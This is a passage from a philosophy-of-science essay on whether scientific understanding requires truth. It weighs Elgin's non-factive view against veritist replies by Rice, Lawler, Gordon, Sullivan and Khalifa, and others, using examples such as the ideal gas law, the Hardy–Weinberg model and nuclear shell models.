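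A similar dispute has begun in the philosophy of mind. In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), Michael Kirchhoff argues that idealisations neither represent nor misrepresent anything, so claims based on them are neither true nor false. Drayson, in *Challenging Kirchhoff on the Semantics of Models and Theories*, asks how scientists could then use a model to reason about a target it does not represent. She suggests that he could avoid calling idealisations misrepresentations by adopting Frigg and Nguyen's reading, on which they can be accurate. In his *Author's Reply to Zoe Drayson*, Kirchhoff says that his doubts concern only the idealised parts of models, which he thinks are mixed with other parts. But Frigg and Nguyen's keys are meant for exactly those idealised parts, so he must still choose whether to accept their reading.

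### How much depends on the word "true"

Much of the dispute between Elgin and the veritists is verbal. Suppose a biologist applies the Hardy–Weinberg model to a herd of 5,000. On Elgin's description, she accepts a falsehood about the herd's size, within limits and without believing it. On Frigg and Nguyen's, she believes, truly, that the herd is large enough for her purpose. Either way, she does the same calculation, trusts it for the same questions, and stops trusting it at the same point. Elgin calls the model a falsehood because it is not wholly and literally true, and Frigg and Nguyen agree that it isn't. Elgin also requires understanding to be grounded in fact, so on her view too the model's success must depend on how the herd really is.

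One substantive difference is what the biologist has to know. If a key is something people can state, someone who uses a model well but can't say how far to trust it has no key. If an implicit key is enough, as Frigg and Nguyen say, having one comes close to what Elgin calls accepting a model, which is being able and willing to use it within its limits. The drivers who judge distances in a wing mirror fit Elgin's description better, and the shipbuilders fit Frigg and Nguyen's.

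They also differ about what the model is for after people have used the key to derive claims from it. Frigg and Nguyen think the truth lies in those claims, and nothing in their account prevents someone from learning them from a list. Elgin thinks people understand gases and populations in terms of the models themselves, so someone who had only the list would lack some of that understanding.

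## Whether understanding consists only of the truths models reveal

A physicist who treats a clock as an ideal pendulum assumes that its rod has no weight. The model helps her understand that a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing, which is very nearly true of real clocks. The model could therefore be inaccurate even if what she understands through it is true. Frigg and Nguyen hold that the model is accurate and that what she understands is true, because they interpret the model using a key that translates its features into claims about the target. Other philosophers agree with Elgin that the model is false but hold that what the physicist understands is true.

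Rice thinks philosophers have confused these questions. They ask how a model helps scientists understand something and look for the answer in the features the model represents correctly. Since most theories of explanation require truth, they conclude that a model that gets important causes wrong can't help anyone understand.

### Falsehoods at the edges

Philosophers call a view of understanding factive if it requires truth. On a strictly factive view, nothing false can be part of what a person understands. Moderately factive views allow falsehoods that are not central. Elgin's view is non-factive, since she allows central falsehoods as long as the whole is grounded in fact. Ross points out that her evidence, which consists of idealisations and superseded theories, is familiar from the old debate about whether to believe scientific theories. Her conclusion about understanding is new.

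Gordon (2019), in *Elgin on understanding*, develops Jonathan Kvanvig's moderately factive view. Kvanvig had not explained which beliefs are central, so Gordon proposes that a belief is central if being wrong about it would make a person much less reliable at predicting or reasoning about the topic. Someone who thinks Socialist Realism began in 1931 instead of 1932 can still reason well about modern Russian history, but someone who wrongly believes that a relative committed a series of murders will misjudge nearly everything about him.

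Elgin had argued that Copernicus understood something about the heavens although central parts of his theory were false. Gordon answers that Copernicus's mistake about the sun's absolute position was not central to what he did understand, the relation between the Earth and the sun. Elgin replies that Copernicus also wrongly believed the Earth's orbit is a circle. Astronomers of the time were strongly committed to circular motion, so this belief is harder to treat as peripheral.

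Whether a false belief is central or peripheral depends, by Gordon's own test, on what one wants to predict. Copernicus put the sun slightly off the centre of the Earth's circular orbit. Such a circle can give the sun's direction to within about one minute of arc, a thirtieth of the sun's apparent width. But it makes the Earth's distance from the sun vary by more than 6 per cent over the year, when the real variation is about 3.4 per cent. The false belief that the orbit is circular is therefore peripheral to predicting where the sun will appear but central to predicting how far away it is. Gordon's view needs a purpose to determine what is central, much as Elgin's needs one to determine what is true enough.

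Elgin thinks idealised models are a more serious problem for Gordon than Copernicus's theory is, because nobody ever took the models to be factual. If scientists understand gases at all, they do so through some strictly false model, which they can't treat as peripheral. Rice adds that a rule about false beliefs doesn't cover idealisations, since scientists rarely believe them.

Idealisations also break the link Gordon relies on when she suggests that, other things being equal, a false belief does more harm the more beliefs depend on it. Much of the theory of gases depends on the assumption that molecules don't interact, yet at low pressure the falsity of this assumption does almost no harm. Whether the assumption is central or peripheral therefore depends on whether one counts what people derive from it or the errors it causes.

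### Throwing away the ladder

Lawler (2019), in *Scientific understanding and felicitous legitimate falsehoods*, avoids this problem by arguing that scientists extract truths from a false model and that only those truths belong to the content of their understanding. She compares the model to Ludwig Wittgenstein's ladder, which people need to reach the top of a wall but not once they are there. She still allows that a falsehood can have epistemic value because it is that particular falsehood.

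Elgin first objects that Lawler ties understanding too closely to explanation. The student with the orrery understands Mercury's apparent motion without being able to explain it. Galileo showed, without explaining why, that heavy bodies don't fall faster than light ones. If heavier bodies fell faster, a large stone might fall at a speed of eight and a small one at four. If they were tied together, the small stone should slow the large one, so the pair should fall more slowly than eight. But the pair is heavier than the large stone, so it should also fall faster than eight. These are good examples of understanding without explanation, but what the student and Galileo's readers come to understand is true, so Lawler could accept both cases and still claim that the content of understanding is true.

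Elgin's other objection is that someone who has a true explanation of how gases behave, but no reason to think it true, does not understand gases. She holds that the models connect the explanation to the facts, so people who discarded the models might have no reason to believe the truths they had learned from them.

Nuclear physics has cases like this. Many shell-model calculations suggest that a nucleus with 114 protons and 184 neutrons would last much longer than its neighbours, because its shells would be full. Nobody has made this nucleus, so a physicist who forgot the shell model would have no reason to believe the claim, even if it is true. But an extractionist can include in what she understands the further truth that shell-model calculations have been reliable for many other nuclei. That truth supports the claim without requiring her to think that neutrons move the way the model describes.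 She still has to remember the model, but its assumptions need not be part of what she understands.

Le Bihan (2019), in *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods*, reads Elgin as holding that falsehoods help a model exemplify features of its target, and are valuable as a means of getting at the partial truths the model contains. Elgin's requirement that a model and its target share the feature the model exemplifies gives this reading some support.

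Elgin rejects the view that understanding consists only of the truths models reveal, because she doesn't recognise degrees of truth. For her a partial truth is false, so a veritist who requires truth has to reject it as well. She also thinks that when the truth is too complicated to use, an inaccurate model is preferable for understanding and reasoning, not second best. Her argument about partial truth works against a model taken as a single claim. But a veritist can accept the first half of "this tank holds 0.4 moles of gas, and its molecules have no size", even though the whole is false. Le Bihan's proposal therefore works best for models that people can separate into true and false claims.

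### Truths about what would happen

Rice doubts that scientists can take most models apart in this way, and he offers a version of extraction that doesn't require it. He grants that idealised models often distort the very factors that matter, but he thinks scientists can still get modal information from them, meaning truths about what would or would not change if things were different. On his account, a person understands a phenomenon if she grasps some correct modal information about it and can fit that information into a larger body of beliefs about the phenomenon, most of which are true. Someone who understands the motion of the planets knows, for example, how it would differ if the Earth had much less mass. Rice calls this position Understanding Realism because he thinks science aims at truth, but he looks for that truth in what scientists understand instead of in their models.

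His account requires less truth than the word "factive" suggests. It allows a person who understands something to hold some false beliefs about it, perhaps even central ones. Rice says there is no fixed percentage of beliefs that must be true and that some matter more than others, depending on the context. He writes that the body of information is often "true enough" to meet his requirement. Elgin also sets a threshold that depends on the context, but she applies it to what scientists accept rather than to what they believe, as Rice does.

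Rice believes his account handles conflicting models better than Elgin's. Physicists use more than thirty models of the nucleus. Elgin says a nucleus can share some properties with a liquid drop and others with a shell, but Rice replies that the models often disagree about the same property, such as whether the particles move almost independently. He suggests that each model provides truths about a different range of changes to the nucleus. The drop model, for example, provides truths about splitting a nucleus, and the shell model about removing a neutron from one. These truths are consistent with each other even though the models conflict. Elgin could say much the same about the patterns the models exemplify, as long as she doesn't claim that the models exemplify how the particles move.

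Elgin's main reply to Rice is that much modal information is worthless. "If pigs had wings, they could fly" may be true, but it doesn't help anyone understand pigs or flight. Nor does it help anyone understand gases to learn that PV = nRT would still hold if nobody had invented the bicycle. This refutes Rice's claim that more modal information always means better understanding. He can drop that claim and count only truths about the system itself, which excludes the bicycle example. But he still needs a standard of relevance, because it is also a truth about the system that the pressure in a tank would be the same if someone painted the tank green. Elgin uses exemplification and the user's question to decide what is relevant.

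Rice recognises that he must also explain why anyone should trust what a false model implies about other conditions. Part of his answer is that very different systems can depend on the same things in the same way, which physicists call universality. Below a critical temperature, which is 31 degrees Celsius for carbon dioxide, a substance can exist as a liquid and a vapour side by side. As it warms towards that temperature, the densities of the two converge, and close to it the difference falls by about 20 per cent each time the remaining gap in temperature halves. The Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets, gives the same figure for its magnetisation, while the van der Waals equation, which describes molecules, gives 29 per cent. Physicists trust the Ising model here because they can show that the details of the forces between molecules stop mattering near the critical temperature. This is good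 evidence for Rice, since the Ising model is more obviously false of a fluid than the van der Waals equation is. Elgin accepts the importance of universality, and says that in this case the model exemplifies a pattern it shares with the fluid.

### What someone learns from the Hardy–Weinberg model

Rice's other answer is that some models, such as his example of the Hardy–Weinberg model, simply describe a system that differs from real ones in stated ways. To test his view, one can write out the truth that biologists draw from the model. As before, p and q are the shares of A and a in a herd's gene pool.

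*If each newborn's two copies were independent random draws from this pool, and the genes did not mutate, the newborn would have a chance of p² of being AA, 2pq of being Aa and q² of being aa.*

This conditional is true of a herd of fifty as well as of an infinite one, because it concerns each newborn's chances, not the exact proportions in the herd. A few lines of algebra prove it, so it keeps its support when the biologist puts the model aside, and Elgin's objection about evidence has no force in this case.

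Somebody could memorise the sentence without understanding much genetics, however. Take red–green colour blindness, which depends on genes on the X chromosome. Men have one X chromosome and women have two. In northern Europe about 8 per cent of men are colour-blind. If a single gene were responsible, about 0.64 per cent of women would be too, because a woman would need two faulty copies and 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064. The actual share is about 0.4 per cent. A biologist who understands the reasoning behind the conditional can suspect that two different genes are involved, and that a woman with one fault of each kind sees normally. About 2 per cent of men have one kind of fault and 6 per cent the other, so the expected share of women is

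0.02² + 0.06² = 0.0004 + 0.0036 = 0.4 per cent

The person who memorised the sentence could not have worked this out. She lacks both the ability to use the conditional and the other truths that connect it to chromosomes and vision, but none of what she lacks is a falsehood. The biologist supposes that parents' genes combine at random, as one supposes something in a proof, and she can do so without asserting it of the population. But she has to suppose it again for each new question, so she never finishes with the model as Lawler's climber finishes with the ladder.

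The case supports the factive views about content, but it is also the kind that suits them best. Understanding here is more than a list of truths, and Rice agrees, since he requires people to grasp how their information fits together. To apply the conditional to a real herd, a biologist also has to know how far its mating departs from random, which she learns by observing the herd. The example of the undiscovered nucleus is harder, because most of the evidence there is the model's own success.

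### Whether falsehoods are only convenient

Nawar and Le Bihan allow that falsehoods may be valuable as a means to understanding, even if the content of understanding is true. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argue that nobody has shown that falsehoods have even this value. In their view, the false parts of idealisations are convenient because they make calculations easier and important features more noticeable, but only the parts that are at least approximately true have epistemic value.

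They support this with a three-step argument, which they apply to several well-known idealisations. One example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Two types of actor live on a grid like a checkerboard, and an actor moves to an empty square if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own type. The grid ends up segregated, although no actor demands even a majority of its own type. The model assumes that anyone can move freely, but real people can't, because moving costs money everywhere and places such as Baltimore once had laws that enforced segregation.

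Sullivan and Khalifa point out that these false assumptions mainly simplify the simulation. They find a more accurate route to the same result in later models that use surveys of what people actually prefer. They argue that the idealised model is informative only where it agrees with the more accurate ones. If the surveys had shown that laws and prejudice caused all segregation, Schelling's model would have given no reason to think that milder preferences cause any.

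The last step is convincing as a point about evidence, since a simulation alone can't establish why Baltimore is segregated. The middle step is weaker. Sullivan and Khalifa describe causal models inferred from data by standard statistical methods as "devoid of idealizations". But researchers who use these methods commonly assume that effects are linear and additive and that errors are independent. These assumptions are rarely exactly true, so Sullivan and Khalifa's example replaces a crude idealisation with subtler ones.

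The step works better for gases. At low density the virial equation gives the ideal gas law without the assumption that molecules don't interact, because the terms for their interactions become tiny. Someone might reply that the false assumption is still valuable because it makes it easier to see that the interactions are irrelevant. Sullivan and Khalifa answer that being easy to notice is not an epistemic good, since propaganda can be very noticeable. They also imagine people who can grasp that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases only by accepting that gas particles are a community that has banished Einstein. The story leads these people to a truth, but it would be odd to say that it has epistemic value. They conclude that accepting a claim has epistemic value as a means only if the claim is approximately true and epistemically valuable claims follow from it.

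The requirement of approximate truth rules out the story about Einstein, but other requirements could too. The story helps only because of a quirk of the people who accept it, and nothing about pressure follows from it. The assumption that molecules don't interact helps anyone who can do the derivation, and physicists can check how large an error it causes. A rule that let a falsehood contribute to understanding only if people can reliably derive truths from it would exclude the story and keep the assumption.

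Sullivan and Khalifa make their most general point in discussing quantum billiards, systems in which a particle bounces around an enclosure, such as one shaped like a stadium. In quantum mechanics the particle has no exact path, but the probability of finding it is often concentrated along a few of the paths that a tiny billiard ball would follow. The philosopher Alisa Bokulich holds that physicists understand this better if they refer to those fictional paths than if they only solve the quantum equations. Sullivan and Khalifa reply that the paths make the model easier to understand, and that she has mistaken understanding a model for understanding the world.

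Sullivan and Khalifa admit that scientists can get an understanding of the world only from models that they find legible. Someone who agrees with Elgin could argue that legibility is part of what makes a model epistemically good because it affects which patterns a person can grasp and use. Its being necessary for understanding wouldn't be enough, since scientists also need oxygen. In the abstract of her 2022 paper, Elgin makes a stronger claim, that many real regularities "show up only under idealizing assumptions". For any such regularity, Sullivan and Khalifa have no accurate way to reach it that could replace the idealised one. They do have one for the gas and the Hardy–Weinberg model.

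### A defence of false premises

Khalifa had earlier defended the opposite side in *Non-Factive Understanding*, written with Doyle, Egan and colleagues. They call understanding non-factive if at least one falsehood helps people understand something, and people would not understand that thing better by dropping the falsehood or replacing it with something more accurate. Copernicus's circles fail the second condition because Kepler's ellipses improved on them.

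Their example is a derivation of the ideal gas law from the behaviour of molecules. It starts with the partition function Z, which roughly measures how many states a gas can be in. If the N molecules of a gas don't interact, each can be anywhere in the volume V regardless of the others. Doubling the volume then doubles the possibilities for one molecule, quadruples them for two, and so on, so Z is proportional to V multiplied by itself N times. The pressure depends on how fast the logarithm of Z grows with the volume:

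P = kT × d(ln Z)/dV = NkT/V

Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Since Nk equals nR, this is the ideal gas law. If molecules attract one another, the position of one affects where the others are likely to be, and the simple count fails.

Elgin often writes as if the ideal gas law described molecules without size, but PV = nRT doesn't refer to molecules. The assumption that they have no size is used in deriving the law. Doyle and colleagues therefore distinguish the law, which is what people understand, from their basis for understanding it, which includes the false assumption. They also doubt that "the molecules do not interact" is approximately true in any ordinary sense, since all the molecules in a real gas interact.

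The main rival to this derivation starts from the virial equation. Doyle and colleagues compare the two on four features that they think contribute to understanding. The false assumption makes the calculation easier. Both derivations explain the law. The idealised derivation shows more clearly that interactions are irrelevant at low density, while the virial one shows more clearly why. Both can help physicists construct new models, though the idealised one has the better record. For example, treating liquid helium as a gas of atoms that don't interact predicts a sudden change of state at a little over 3 kelvin, and real helium becomes a superfluid, a liquid that flows without friction, at 2.17 kelvin. They conclude that the derivation with the false assumption is at least as good overall as the virial one.

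They also argue that even the virial derivation needs an idealisation, in which the volume and the number of molecules grow without limit while their ratio stays the same. This doesn't support their case, because the first correction in the virial equation depends on the density, which stays the same in that limit. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and ordinary pressure, the correction is about half a per cent, however large the tank. It becomes small because the gas is thin, which is a fact about real gases. Physicists do use the limit of infinite size to derive the virial equation, but a tank with more than 10²² molecules is so close to that limit that the difference is negligible.

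Helium is better evidence, since nobody would call liquid helium approximately a gas without interactions. But the idealised model succeeds only in part. A gas whose atoms did not interact would undergo a similar change of state and still not be a superfluid, because the frictionless flow depends on the interactions. Physicists keep from the model the truth that the change of state involves many atoms collecting in a single quantum state.

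Doyle and colleagues do not think they have refuted the claim that true belief is the only basic epistemic good. They think falsehoods are valuable as a means to truths about what explains the law and what is irrelevant to it. In a footnote to their later paper, Sullivan and Khalifa report that Khalifa no longer thinks easier calculation and greater salience have epistemic value even as a means. Those are the respects in which the false assumption did best in the comparison of the two derivations. Without them, its remaining advantage is its record in suggesting new models.

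### Potochnik's case for starting from falsehood

Sullivan and Khalifa say they mainly aim to shift the burden of proof to philosophers who see epistemic value in idealisations. In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik tries to shift it back. She grants that a sufficiently careful philosopher can probably keep some version of the requirement of truth. But she asks why anyone should want to, since it is plausible, perhaps obvious, that scientific explanations regularly fall short of complete truth.

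Potochnik argues that an explanation must be accurate and also able to produce understanding in the people who want it. An idealisation helps produce that understanding because it is false. She objects to calling this role mere enabling, because an idealisation has content. The game-theory model of cooperation, for example, represents inheritance as simpler than it is, and its users can tell from this that the real system of inheritance doesn't disturb the pattern. Lawler could answer that this information is itself a truth that a scientist can extract. Potochnik's point is more effective against Sullivan and Khalifa, because correct information about what doesn't matter is more than a convenience.

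Potochnik also argues that a requirement of truth leaves three features of science unexplained. Scientists keep idealised explanations when more accurate ones are available, they have several accounts of the same thing, and those accounts reflect their interests. The philosophers in this debate can explain all three without giving up the requirement. Sullivan and Khalifa would say that scientists keep simple models because they are convenient. For Rice, several models are useful because they provide different truths about what would happen under other conditions, and scientists' interests can determine which truths they look for. Potochnik's argument is strong against a philosopher who thinks an explanation should always contain as much truth as possible, but weaker against one who requires only that whatever people understand be true.

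Some philosophers would say that an idealised explanation is true of a pattern in gases or populations, rather than of the gases or populations themselves. Potochnik agrees that it often is, but she doesn't count this as veritism, because scientists want to explain the gas. It is strictly true that an ideal gas consists of particles that don't interact, approximately true that some real gases behave as if they consisted of such particles, and false that any real gas does. In an earlier paper, *Idealization and Many Aims*, Potochnik held that idealisation takes understanding further from the truth while still giving rise to scientific knowledge. She now suggests that scientists might understand phenomena through knowledge about patterns. That knowledge would be true in the ordinary way, and a person could be a realist about science without thinking that its explanations are true of the things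 they explain.
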